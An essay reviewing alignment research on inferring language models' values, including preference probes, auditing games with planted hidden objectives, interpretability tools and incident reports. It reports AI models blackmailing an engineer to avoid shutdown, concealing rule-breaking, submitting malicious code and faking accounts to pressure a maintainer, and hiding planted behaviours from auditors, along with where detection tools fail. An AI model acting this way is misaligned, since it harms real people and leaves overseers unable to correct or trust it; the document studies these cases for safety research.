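An agent's stated preferences are the ones it reports, and its revealed preferences are the ones we infer from its choices. The distinction is hard to draw for language models, because both usually consist of text. Mazeika and colleagues say their method mainly measures stated preferences, since they asked models which outcome they would prefer and the answers had no consequences. They add that GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people over another's if asked outright, although its answers to many separate comparisons imply that it does.

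In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put survey questions to 106 models. They conclude that models do have values, because the models' answers vary with the wording but stay close to a stable centre. However, training a model to describe itself in a certain way could also produce this stability.

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) compared models' choices with the reasons the models gave for them. In one set of problems, a model chose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could keep taking it. The model then named the most important attribute. Similar problems covered policies and software. The researchers tested four model families, with and without extended reasoning.

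The researchers used 400 problems in each set to estimate how much weight each model gave each attribute. They could then work out which attribute contributed most to a new decision. Suppose a model gives safety a weight of 1.5 and efficacy a weight of 1. If one drug is one level safer and two levels more effective than the other, safety contributes 1.5 and efficacy contributes 2. Efficacy therefore contributes more to that choice, even though the model gives safety a higher weight.

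The estimated weights predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems, but the model named the attribute that contributed most only 61.0% of the time. Some of the mismatches were close calls, where two attributes contributed almost equally and either would be a fair answer. When the leading attribute was clearest, the model named it 89.0% of the time.

The researchers also looked at 314 cases in which the attribute the model named as its reason differed from the main driver inferred from its behaviour. Removing the main driver from the problem changed the model's choice in 59.2% of these cases, compared with 36.0% when they removed the named attribute. So the named attribute had some influence, but less than the main driver.

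Models may be better at reporting how likely something is than at reporting why they made a choice. The comparison is rough because Freedman and Toni tested smaller models than the best ones in Smolin and Wilder's study.

Researchers could apply the same method to refusals by writing requests that vary separately in how many people might get hurt, how likely the harm is, whether those people consented, and how alarming the wording is. They could then estimate how much each factor affects whether the model refuses. If wording mattered most for a model that always cited the danger to others, that would be evidence against both the model's explanation and the content claim.

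### Same behaviour, different reasons

Two models can make the same choices for different reasons, however carefully researchers measure those choices. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such a pair by training two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on documents explaining why an assistant has certain tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. In one copy's documents, the reason was that the assistant valued affordable things, and in the other's, it was that the assistant valued American things. The researchers then trained both copies identically on the cheese preferences themselves.

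Someone could have asked the two copies thousands of questions about their tastes in cheese without being able to tell them apart. The difference appeared only when the researchers asked about other subjects. The first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

Refusal rates have the same weakness. Here is what we might expect from a model that values people's safety and from one that has only learned to refuse alarming requests:

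| Situation | Values people's safety | Refuses alarming requests |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks how to build a bomb | Refuses | Refuses |
| A programmer asks how to kill a child process | Answers | May refuse |
| The quickest way to finish a repair would disable a carbon monoxide alarm | Finds another way or warns the user | Disables the alarm |

A test of requests like the first would give both models the same score, no matter how long it was. Only the other situations can separate the models, because the two explanations predict different behaviour there. A single failure still proves little, since a model might value people's safety but not know what the alarm was for.

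It would be reassuring if models tended to pick up the deeper reason by themselves. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, tested this by showing models examples of a user's choices in which a value always went together with a superficial feature. They then separated the two:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples (the user always picks option 1) | Avoids harm, formal language | Promotes justice, informal language |
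| Test | Avoids harm, informal language | Promotes justice, formal language |

A model would predict option 1 in the test if it had picked up the value and option 2 if it had picked up the style. On average, nine models' predictions matched the value only 30% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Showing them more examples made almost no difference, and telling them to predict based on the value raised the figure only to 33%.

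The models were predicting what somebody else would choose, so the study doesn't test their own values, and a user who has picked formal language 40 times in a row may well like formal language. The models are also old (the newest was GPT-4.1), and learning from examples in a prompt may differ from learning in training. But the study shows how easily a model can base its predictions on a superficial feature when the examples also fit another explanation. Examples of refusal are often ambiguous in the same way.

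### Training a model on reasons

Anthropic faced a practical version of this problem when its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe several attempts to fix this in Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour in three such scenarios:

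| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| The model resists similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| The model advises users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The second row is surprising because the model saw about 10,000 examples of the right action in situations much like the test, yet its behaviour barely improved. The last row is even more surprising because in that training the model only gave advice and never faced a temptation itself.

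The low rates in the last two rows are almost the same, but Kutasov and colleagues found that the model trained on advice did better in a broader assessment of its behaviour. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on scenarios like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Anyone comparing scores on the original test would have missed this difference.

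Kutasov and colleagues think that teaching a model the principles behind good behaviour can work better than only demonstrating it. The quality of the examples could also explain part of the improvement, since Claude rewrote every response in the advice data to fit Anthropic's document describing the character it wants Claude to have. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) also reports that, in small models, training on reasons generalises better. One behaviour in its experiments was resistance to being shut down, so this method can presumably spread bad values as well as good ones.

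Behaviour that generalises widely does not prove that a model holds a value. Li and colleagues compared training documents that explained the values behind five rules with documents that added many more detailed rules. Both reduced misbehaviour in situations unlike the training examples, so a long list of rules can also generalise to many new cases. The explanations worked better when models twisted their own safety rules to justify doing harm, which sometimes happened. In Qwen2.5-32B, the explanations reduced this from 20% to 2%, compared with 12% for the extra rules. A model that understands what a rule is for should be harder to mislead about what the rule permits.

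A model may have learned a great deal about a character's values without fully adopting them. After training on documents about Claude's character, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Models may also recognise some of these scenarios as tests, in which case their good behaviour there would be weaker evidence of how they act elsewhere.

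### A direction for what a model prefers

If a model has values that shape many different choices, researchers might be able to find something inside it that drives those choices. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call an evaluative representation, which represents how good something is from the model's point of view in its current context. For example, an evaluative representation might represent an ice cream as good, while a descriptive representation, which represents what something is like, might represent it as cold.

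The researchers gave Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks and had it choose one and complete it, so its choices had a consequence, unlike those in the earlier studies. The 6,000 tasks included mathematics problems, everyday requests and harmful requests. They scored the tasks with the same kind of utility function as Mazeika and colleagues, then trained a probe to predict each task's score from the model's activations.

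The probe's predictions correlated with the scores of new tasks at about 0.87, and at 0.83 when the tasks came from a topic it had not been trained on. The probe could still have been reading a descriptive representation, such as the task's topic. If Gemma tends to choose mathematics tasks, a probe that only detects mathematics will predict its choices fairly well.

To rule this out, the researchers kept the tasks the same and changed what the model preferred. When they told the model it adored cheese, the probe scored tasks about cheese higher and the model tended to choose them more. They also had the model play an evil character. The probe normally scored harmless responses 4.52 points above harmful ones, but for the evil character it scored the harmful ones 1.15 points higher. A second probe, trained on a separate program that only encodes text, still scored the harmless responses higher.

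Finally, they added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Gemma chose the former between about 1% and 99% of the time, depending on the strength and sign of the change. Random directions had no effect. An earlier report on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, had found a shift of only about 17%. The later experiments applied the direction at an earlier layer, which probably explains much of the difference.

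This direction is more likely than a refusal direction to be part of a value. A refusal direction makes a model decline whatever the request, while the preference direction affects which of two acceptable tasks the model chooses and responds when the model's preferences change. Adding it also made Gemma comply with many harmful requests it would normally refuse, and subtracting it made Gemma refuse some harmless ones. Applying it to a passage describing misconduct changed whether the model pointed out the problem without being asked. On a representationalist view, a state that represents options as better or worse and influences choices, refusals and warnings comes close to meeting the requirements for a value.

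It is less clear that the direction is related to concern for people. Gemma's low scores for harmful tasks show that it avoids them, but someone can dread firing employees without caring what happens to them afterwards. The probe also distinguished true statements from false ones, so it may measure something broader than liking, such as whether a response suits the character the model is playing. Gilg and colleagues argue against the simplest version of this idea, noting that steering could make the evil character choose helpful tasks.

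If the same direction represents what the Assistant likes and what a sadistic character likes, finding it doesn't tell us which character's values the model has. The Assistant's aversion to harm would be in whatever part of the computation gives harmful tasks a low score when the model is playing the Assistant, and the researchers have not traced that part.

The evidence that the direction controls choices also comes from a single model. The probe worked at least as well in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, but steering had no comparable effect there, and a probe trained on the default Assistant failed almost completely on a version of the model retrained as a sadist. Even in Gemma, other directions predict preferences, so this one may be only part of what determines them. In the earlier report, a probe could partly predict the finished model's preferences from Gemma's activations before post-training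 (correlation 0.63 on new topics). The pretrained model may already represent what different characters would like, or it may represent complicated facts about tasks that happen to correlate with being liked.

To test whether the direction reflects concern about harm, researchers could keep a task the same and change only its effect on people. For example, they could ask Gemma to shut off a building's water, saying in one version that the building is empty and in another that a patient inside depends on the water. If Gemma cared about the patient, the task's score should be lower in the second version, and Gemma should be less willing to do it.

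## Tests of interpretability tools against known answers

We have no independent record of what Gemma cares about, so we couldn't check an interpretability tool's answer. Researchers get around this with auditing games, in which they train a model to pursue a particular aim, then ask investigators who don't know the aim to find it. Because the researchers know the aim, they can check the investigators' answer, which is rarely possible for claims about what a model pursues.

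Researchers can test an interpretability tool by planting an aim in a model and checking whether the tool finds it. The test is fair only if the planted aim is about as hard to detect as one that a model picks up in ordinary training, and it isn't obvious that the two are alike.

### A planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted an objective involving reward models in a language model. A reward model is a program that imitates human ratings to score an assistant's responses during training. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the assistant can learn to exploit them.

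Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the training in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The model first learned from text that included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, to dangerous ones, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so.

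Chocolate and doctors are unrelated except that both are on the list. We would have no reason to expect the other five habits from a model that had only learned 47, but we would expect them from a model that pursued high scores. So the planted objective resembles a value, though not an admirable one, more than a single planted habit would.

Teams of investigators then examined the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), one successful method was to inspect which learned features were active. The 2025 paper also introduced a technique that needs no access to internals, in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. This could reveal a secret because the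 model may have learned to keep it only when answering as the assistant.

These successes are less encouraging than they sound because they relied on the training data. In a later version of the game, AI agents replaced the human teams. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents could succeed with features learned from data that included the documents about the invented study, but failed with features learned from other text. The features may have been little more than a way to search for incriminating documents. If a model picked up a bad aim in ordinary training, there might be no such document to find.

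### Turning activations into sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed a tool that doesn't need those documents, the natural language autoencoder. It uses three copies of the model under investigation:

1. The target stays fixed. It reads some text, and the researchers record an activation from one layer.
2. The verbaliser receives this activation in place of a word and writes a few short passages describing it.
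3. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation.

Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that let the reconstructor get close to the original activation, and it adjusts the reconstructor to get closer. The researchers measure success as

1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

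If always guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The autoencoders in the paper scored between 0.6 and 0.8. At first, the verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore started by training both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text, which raised the score to between 0.3 and 0.4.

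This procedure doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable. The verbaliser and the reconstructor could therefore have developed a private code, but paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so their ordinary meaning seems to carry most of the information. Many of the details were still false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that wasn't in the text. Claims about general themes were more reliable, as were claims that recurred at several tokens. These checks work only for claims about the text, which anyone can read, and not for claims about what the model was thinking.

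Editing a description of a model's activation provides some evidence that what it describes affects behaviour. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number in a prompt that also included a line of code rewarding even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than it did after a random change. This is good evidence that something like a belief mediated the model's choice. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers had trouble reproducing it through Anthropic's public interface.

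### Finding the planted objective without the documents

The researchers tried the autoencoder on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with the reward model objective. The auditor was another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. To succeed, it had to establish that Haiku knew its odd behaviours exploited known errors in reward models.

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors without access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time with the autoencoder, and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions of its activations that labelled the chocolate as a known bias of reward models. Learned features also revealed the chocolate, but they didn't show why the model had added it.

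If the description was accurate, the autoencoder found the aim behind a behaviour, which a refusal direction leaves out. But the verbaliser started as a copy of the model with the planted objective, so it had also learned about the invented study. It might have added the connection to reward models itself, even if the activation represented only chocolate in a recipe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a verbaliser could in principle infer information that isn't in the activation.

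Another of their results counts against the explanation that the verbaliser made the connection by itself. Descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not reward models, and we would expect a verbaliser working alone to make the connection at either layer. The source of the connection hardly matters to an auditor, because a correct lead is useful either way. But a representationalist can say that the model acted on this aim only if the aim is in the model's activations, and not just in the verbaliser's description of them.

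Auditors didn't find significantly more odd behaviours when they used the autoencoder. This is a little disappointing, because knowing a model's goal should help to predict its other behaviour, and a claim about its dispositions is a set of such predictions.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

A single planted objective can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour using either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They also trained the models not to confess, either by example alone or by also penalising confessions.

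The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any matched the planted behaviour.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The target continues raw text, with a helper model supplying many prompts | 58.0% |
| The target writes the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
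| The investigator chooses how the target's reply begins, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. Similarly, one of the agents in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* found seven of ten planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel.

The five tools that use a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, the models trained on documents and taught by example not to confess. They made little difference on models trained on conversations, and when the training had also penalised confessions, the investigator did slightly worse with them. Honesty steering did badly partly because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which misled the investigator.

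Internal tools sometimes made a large difference. For one model with a hidden scepticism about AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 when it could see learned features about AI governance. Another model cheated on programming tests by writing in the expected answers. Its features clearly concerned programming problems, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. It had found features related to the behaviour without working out what the model would do, though a better investigator might have succeeded with the same evidence.

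The benchmark also includes something very close to the value claim. Sheshadri and colleagues describe some of the models as caring strongly about animal welfare and withholding information from users who might harm animals. With chat alone, the investigator identified this behaviour in 60 of 64 runs. But the known answer here is a pattern of behaviour. The researchers know what they trained the models to do and checked that the models do it, but this doesn't tell them whether the models care about animals. Even a perfect score on AuditBench would show only that a tool is good at finding dispositions.

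A failed search is also weak evidence that there is nothing to find. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour like these. If an investigator who would detect it 58% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 10%. On the hardest group of models, where the average success rate across tools was 22%, it would fall only to about 16%. Both figures are for an investigator who never raises a false alarm, and they would be higher for one who sometimes does.

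### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested interpretability tools on behaviour that arose by itself. They looked for surprising responses, mostly to real users' prompts, and had an AI investigator edit the prompts to find what caused each response.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B about a program containing the function *randomNum(max, min)*. The function multiplies a random number by the first value, rounds down and adds the second, so *randomNum(10, 2)* gives a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma put the top of the range at 9 and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the two values *a* and *b*, Gemma made it in only 1 of 30, which showed that the original names had caused the mistake.

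The researchers turned such experiments into a prediction test. They gave an AI predictor the original conversation and a proposed edit, and it estimated the probability that the edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, the researchers counted an edit as having a real effect if it changed the rate by at least 50 points and no effect if it changed the rate by at most 15, and they excluded edits that fell in between. Renaming the values changed the rate by 83 points, so it counted as a real effect.

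Some predictors could also use one of three tools that read the target's activations: a natural language autoencoder, a set of learned features, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. The table gives results for Gemma on 1,294 proposed edits. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

| Information | Opus 4.8 as predictor | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
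|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With learned features | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two made Gemini considerably worse at predicting. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B. Karvonen and colleagues also ran another model, Claude Fable 5, overnight to improve how the predictor used the tools, without success.

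The predictors did use the tools, and in one example from an earlier run, a tool misled one of them. A user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". That name was in the prompt only as a default setting for an unrelated function. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that the default setting didn't matter, but changing it eliminated the behaviour. A predictor that saw only the conversation had noticed that the name came from the default setting.

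The researchers searched the autoencoder's descriptions for statements that the edited part of the prompt caused the behaviour. Among 479 edits that had a real effect, they found such a statement for only three, or 0.6%. The tools' descriptions almost always mentioned both the part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not that one led to the other.

Evidence about refusal often has the same gap. A tool might correctly show that a model represents danger and is about to refuse, even when something else causes the refusal. In one case, Karvonen and colleagues investigated why a model helped an employee secretly get around a safety review. They traced the behaviour to a line in the model's instructions telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold". Someone who had found a working harmfulness direction in that model would have had no obvious reason to expect a line about tone to have this effect.

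### Are planted behaviours too easy to read?

One explanation for the difference between these results is that planting a behaviour leaves unusually clear traces. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models' activations before and after training on a narrow subject. The differences revealed the subject even on the first five tokens of random web text unrelated to the training. The researchers also took the difference for a model trained on risky financial advice and added it to that model's activations. When they then asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about high-growth stocks. An AI investigator given this information was more than 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than one that could only chat with the models.

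Szablewski and colleagues tested the explanation more directly. They used several training methods to plant three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food, in small models. They adjusted the training so that the models with each quirk showed it about equally often. Differences in how easily a tool could find the quirk therefore had to come mainly from how the model had learned it.

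The way the researchers trained a quirk into a model made a large difference. Activation oracles led to the right answer about 41% of the time on average across the directly trained models, but only about 11% of the time when the quirk was worked into a model's normal post-training. The figure was 16% for new models trained to imitate the responses of models that already had a quirk. An auditor might therefore miss a behaviour that emerged in ordinary training, even if the same tool easily found that behaviour in a test model.

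The cause of the difference is less clear. Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training removed most of the traces. But when Szablewski and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated data, the oracles' accuracy fell substantially in two comparisons, rose substantially in two and barely changed in four. Their models had only about a billion parameters, so we don't know how much the training method would matter in a large model.

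Many different mechanisms can produce the same disposition, and these results suggest that some are much easier to read than others. If a tool finds no sign of concern for people in a model's activations, the model may still have learned that concern in a form the tool can't read.

### Different questions and missing interventions

Planted behaviours may be easier to read, but that is probably not the whole explanation, because the tests also involve different tasks. In an auditing game, the investigator looks for what is unusual about a model. If a model has learned to keep a secret word, and its activations represent that word when nobody has mentioned it, the word stands out. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, the cause was already in the prompt, where the predictor could read it, and the difficulty was picking it out from everything else.

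Like the secret word, a hidden aim that arose naturally wouldn't be in the prompt, so the negative result may underestimate how useful these tools are for finding hidden aims. The result is more worrying for anyone who wants to use the tools to explain why a model refused a particular request, because that is much closer to the question the predictors faced.

Karvonen and colleagues also excluded interventions from the test. Predictors couldn't edit the prompt, because that would be running the experiment, or steer the model, because that comes close to running it. The result is therefore not evidence against the ablation experiments that support the mediation claim.

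The tools might still have failed if interventions had been allowed. AuditBench included steering, and one kind helped with the easiest models, but honesty steering did harm. Even a successful intervention doesn't show which ordinary changes to a prompt would have the same effect, and a claim about a model's disposition has to cover those changes too.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations may not contain enough information about causes, in which case researchers would also need to trace the model's computation. Alternatively, the activations may contain that information, but current tools may fail to extract it. The test can't distinguish between these possibilities.

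### Learning from experiments instead

Karvonen and colleagues had more success with training. They gave models tens of thousands of examples of edits and the effects on their own behaviour, then asked them about new cases. The models became much better at predicting the effects of edits, and did about as well as Opus 4.8 did from the conversation alone.

To test whether the models had learned to introspect, the researchers trained a different model on the same examples. It predicted the first model's behaviour just as well, so the improvement seems to have come from the record of experiments, which an outsider can also learn from. A model's correct predictions about when it will refuse therefore don't show that it has special access to its reasons.

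Researchers could adapt the test to refusal. A predictor would see a model refuse a harmful request in conversation and estimate whether giving the model tools would change this. In the study by Rodríguez and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell by 84 points, which would count as a real effect. Gemma-4-12B's fell by 16, slightly too much to count as no effect, so researchers running the test would exclude it. Some predictors would also see how strongly each request activated the harmfulness and refusal directions. If this information improved their predictions for new models and settings, locating a mechanism would provide some of the evidence needed for a claim about a model's dispositions. If it didn't, researchers would still have to test a model with tools to learn how it behaves with them.

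## What audits of deployed models have concluded and could conclude

Auditors of a deployed model can't check their conclusions against a known answer planted in advance. Developers and government testers must still judge what a model is likely to do, and they increasingly examine its internals when something goes wrong. Some of their published findings report what was active in the model and also offer an explanation of why it acted as it did.

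### From active features to motives

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, largely because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model calls it the best-aligned model the company had trained "by essentially all available measures". It also describes rare cases of serious misconduct, in some of which the model covered up what it had done. In one case it hid a way around a permissions restriction, and in another it hid that it had seen the correct answer to its task.

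Although features linked to concealment were active during the model's misconduct, Anthropic was fairly confident that the model was pursuing the user's task by unwanted means and had no hidden goal.

Concluding from the features that the model was concealing something assumes that they track concealment by the model itself. They might also be active when it reads about somebody else's cover-up, or when it detects that an innocent action could look like one. Researchers could test this by suppressing the features and checking whether the model then admits what it did. This would provide the same kind of evidence about concealment that an ablation experiment provides about refusal.

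The conclusion that there was no hidden goal needs two more premises. The misconduct must have helped with the user's task, and the investigators must have been likely to find a hidden goal if there was one. The first premise is fairly easy to check, but the second is much harder, since even with the best extra tool on AuditBench, the investigator found the planted behaviour only 58% of the time.

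Behaviour can help here, because the two explanations predict different things:

| Situation | The model only wants to finish the task | The model has a hidden goal |
|---|---|---|
| The permitted method works | Uses it | May break a rule anyway |
| Breaking a rule would not help with the task | Follows the rule | Breaks it if that serves the goal |
| The user cancels the task | Stops | May carry on |

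Even if Anthropic is right that the model has no hidden goal, that is only weak evidence that its values are good. A builder who bribes an inspector to finish a house on time may want only what his client wants, but the bribe still shows that he is willing to act dishonestly to achieve it.

Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, reports that internal analysis indicated awareness that an action was transgressive while the model carried it out. If the researchers have read the internal state correctly, and it concerned the model's own action, then the model didn't break the rule through ignorance. This inference requires less than the one about hidden goals because it doesn't depend on establishing what the model ultimately wanted.

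The model may still have objected to what it was doing, as a smoker may want to stay healthy. But any objection was too weak to stop it, which should matter more to an auditor trying to predict its behaviour.

### An attack on a real developer

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that models had acted against real people during its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and was testing it without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to models on general release. In 9 of 43 runs, the model exceeded the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

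AISI (2026) reports that, in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

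If Mythos 5 had sincerely believed that the maintainer was simulated, the attack would be weak evidence of its attitude to real people, just as shooting characters in a video game is weak evidence of the player's. The direct question makes this excuse less convincing, but a question can also prompt a judgement that the model would not otherwise have made. Someone who drives too fast past a school may say, when asked, that it endangers children, even if they did not think about children while driving.

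Looking inside the model could add to the behavioural evidence here. If a representation of harm to real people was active while the model planned the attack, the model recognised the harm and carried on. If the representation appeared only after the question, the model failed to consider harm it could recognise. Both would be serious failures, but prompting the model to consider who might be affected would be more likely to fix the second.

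*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes this incident and three others partly to "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Motivated reasoning here would mean that the model concluded people were simulated because that conclusion allowed it to continue. Researchers could test this by giving the model the same evidence about whether a developer is real in two tasks, only one of which would be easier if it attacked the developer. If the model concluded much more often in that task that the developer was simulated, its aim would be affecting its belief.

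The weak justifications are also evidence about the model's values. Even if the model thought there was a 95% chance that the maintainer was simulated, there would still be a 1 in 20 chance of attacking a real person. We would expect a model that cared about not harming people to check first, as a demolition crew would if it were 95% sure a building was empty.

Mythos 5 had more reason to check than the models in some earlier incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which models broke into real systems. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Those models should arguably have noticed, but they were acting on false information.

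Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because a model can suspect a simulation in almost any test. If that suspicion always excused bad behaviour, no test could count against the model.

### What Anthropic means by misalignment

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* defines misalignment as "a latent property of a specific computation" that a model performs in a given context. A computation counts as misaligned only if it influences the model's output, or could, and a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution. The constitution is Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave.

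By this definition, a model can be misaligned even when its output looks safe. Suppose the model that refused to tell the nurse the lethal dose had worked out that the figure would save her patient, and refused so that the patient would die. A researcher would see a refusal and might find an ordinary refusal direction behind it, but the computation would be misaligned.

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* put more emphasis on goals than its August report did. One part was headed "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals", which is close to a claim about values. In the August report, goals matter mainly to one subtype, coherent misalignment, in which a model pursues some goal or set of preferences that Anthropic doesn't want it to have. AISI defines alignment in terms of dispositions, as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including within the limits it has been given.

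Two auditors could therefore agree on all the facts about a model and still disagree about whether it is aligned. If a model had a vicious aim that it never acted on, it might meet AISI's definition but not Anthropic's. An audit report that uses the word "aligned" should define it.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi likes Anthropic's definition but would also require that the reasonable person find the computation unacceptable on reflection. He argues that a computation might be illegal or objectionable and still be justified, for example if every available option broke some rule. He also passes on AI safety researcher Nate Soares's point that a model could carelessly set up other AI agents that turn out to be misaligned. An auditor who searched the first model for bad motives would find none, because nothing in its own computation was misaligned.

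### The evidence behind the August report

Anthropic separates misalignment that it already knows about from misalignment that it may have missed. It divides the second kind into pervasive misalignment, which would show up across a broad range of inputs, and context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only under narrower conditions. The risk from each is a product:

risk = (probability that it occurs) × (expected harm if it occurs) × (share of the harm that nobody prevents)

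Here are two imaginary models, with harm in arbitrary units:

| Model | Probability of misalignment | Harm if misaligned | Share not prevented | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful and probably well-meaning | 0.01 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weak and quite possibly malicious | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The risk is the same, so we can't tell from a low risk estimate whether a model has good values. We also need to know which of the three numbers is low, and why.

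Anthropic argues for low risk through a series of claims. Most of the evidence comes from behaviour and training:

| Claim | Main support | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Poor results on tests of hidden reasoning and disguised actions | Behaviour |
| Known misalignment will do little harm | Past misconduct seemed to serve the assigned task | Behaviour, and a judgement about motives |
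| Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models, deliberately misaligned models, a review of training, and an alignment assessment | Behaviour and training history, with some use of internals |
| Unknown severe context-dependent misalignment will do little harm | Similar evidence, which Anthropic trusts less here | The same mixture |
| Catastrophic harm is likely to be mitigated in most cases | Monitoring of models at work | Behaviour |

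A covert capability is an ability to undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on, for example by planning something without revealing it in written reasoning. The first claim, that models lack strong covert capabilities, supports many of the others because Anthropic often treats not having seen a problem as evidence that the problem doesn't exist. That is reasonable only if a problem would probably have been visible. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if the first were wrong.

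thezvi takes some reassurance from natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into readable descriptions, because they can be used to look for suspicions that don't appear in a model's output. But thezvi's argument doesn't depend on finding a part of the model that represents concern for people.

Anthropic also trained some models to be pervasively misaligned, and the models' misconduct wasn't subtle. This suggests that auditors would notice similar misalignment in a released model, although, as in auditing games, planted misalignment may be easier to find than misalignment that arises unintentionally.

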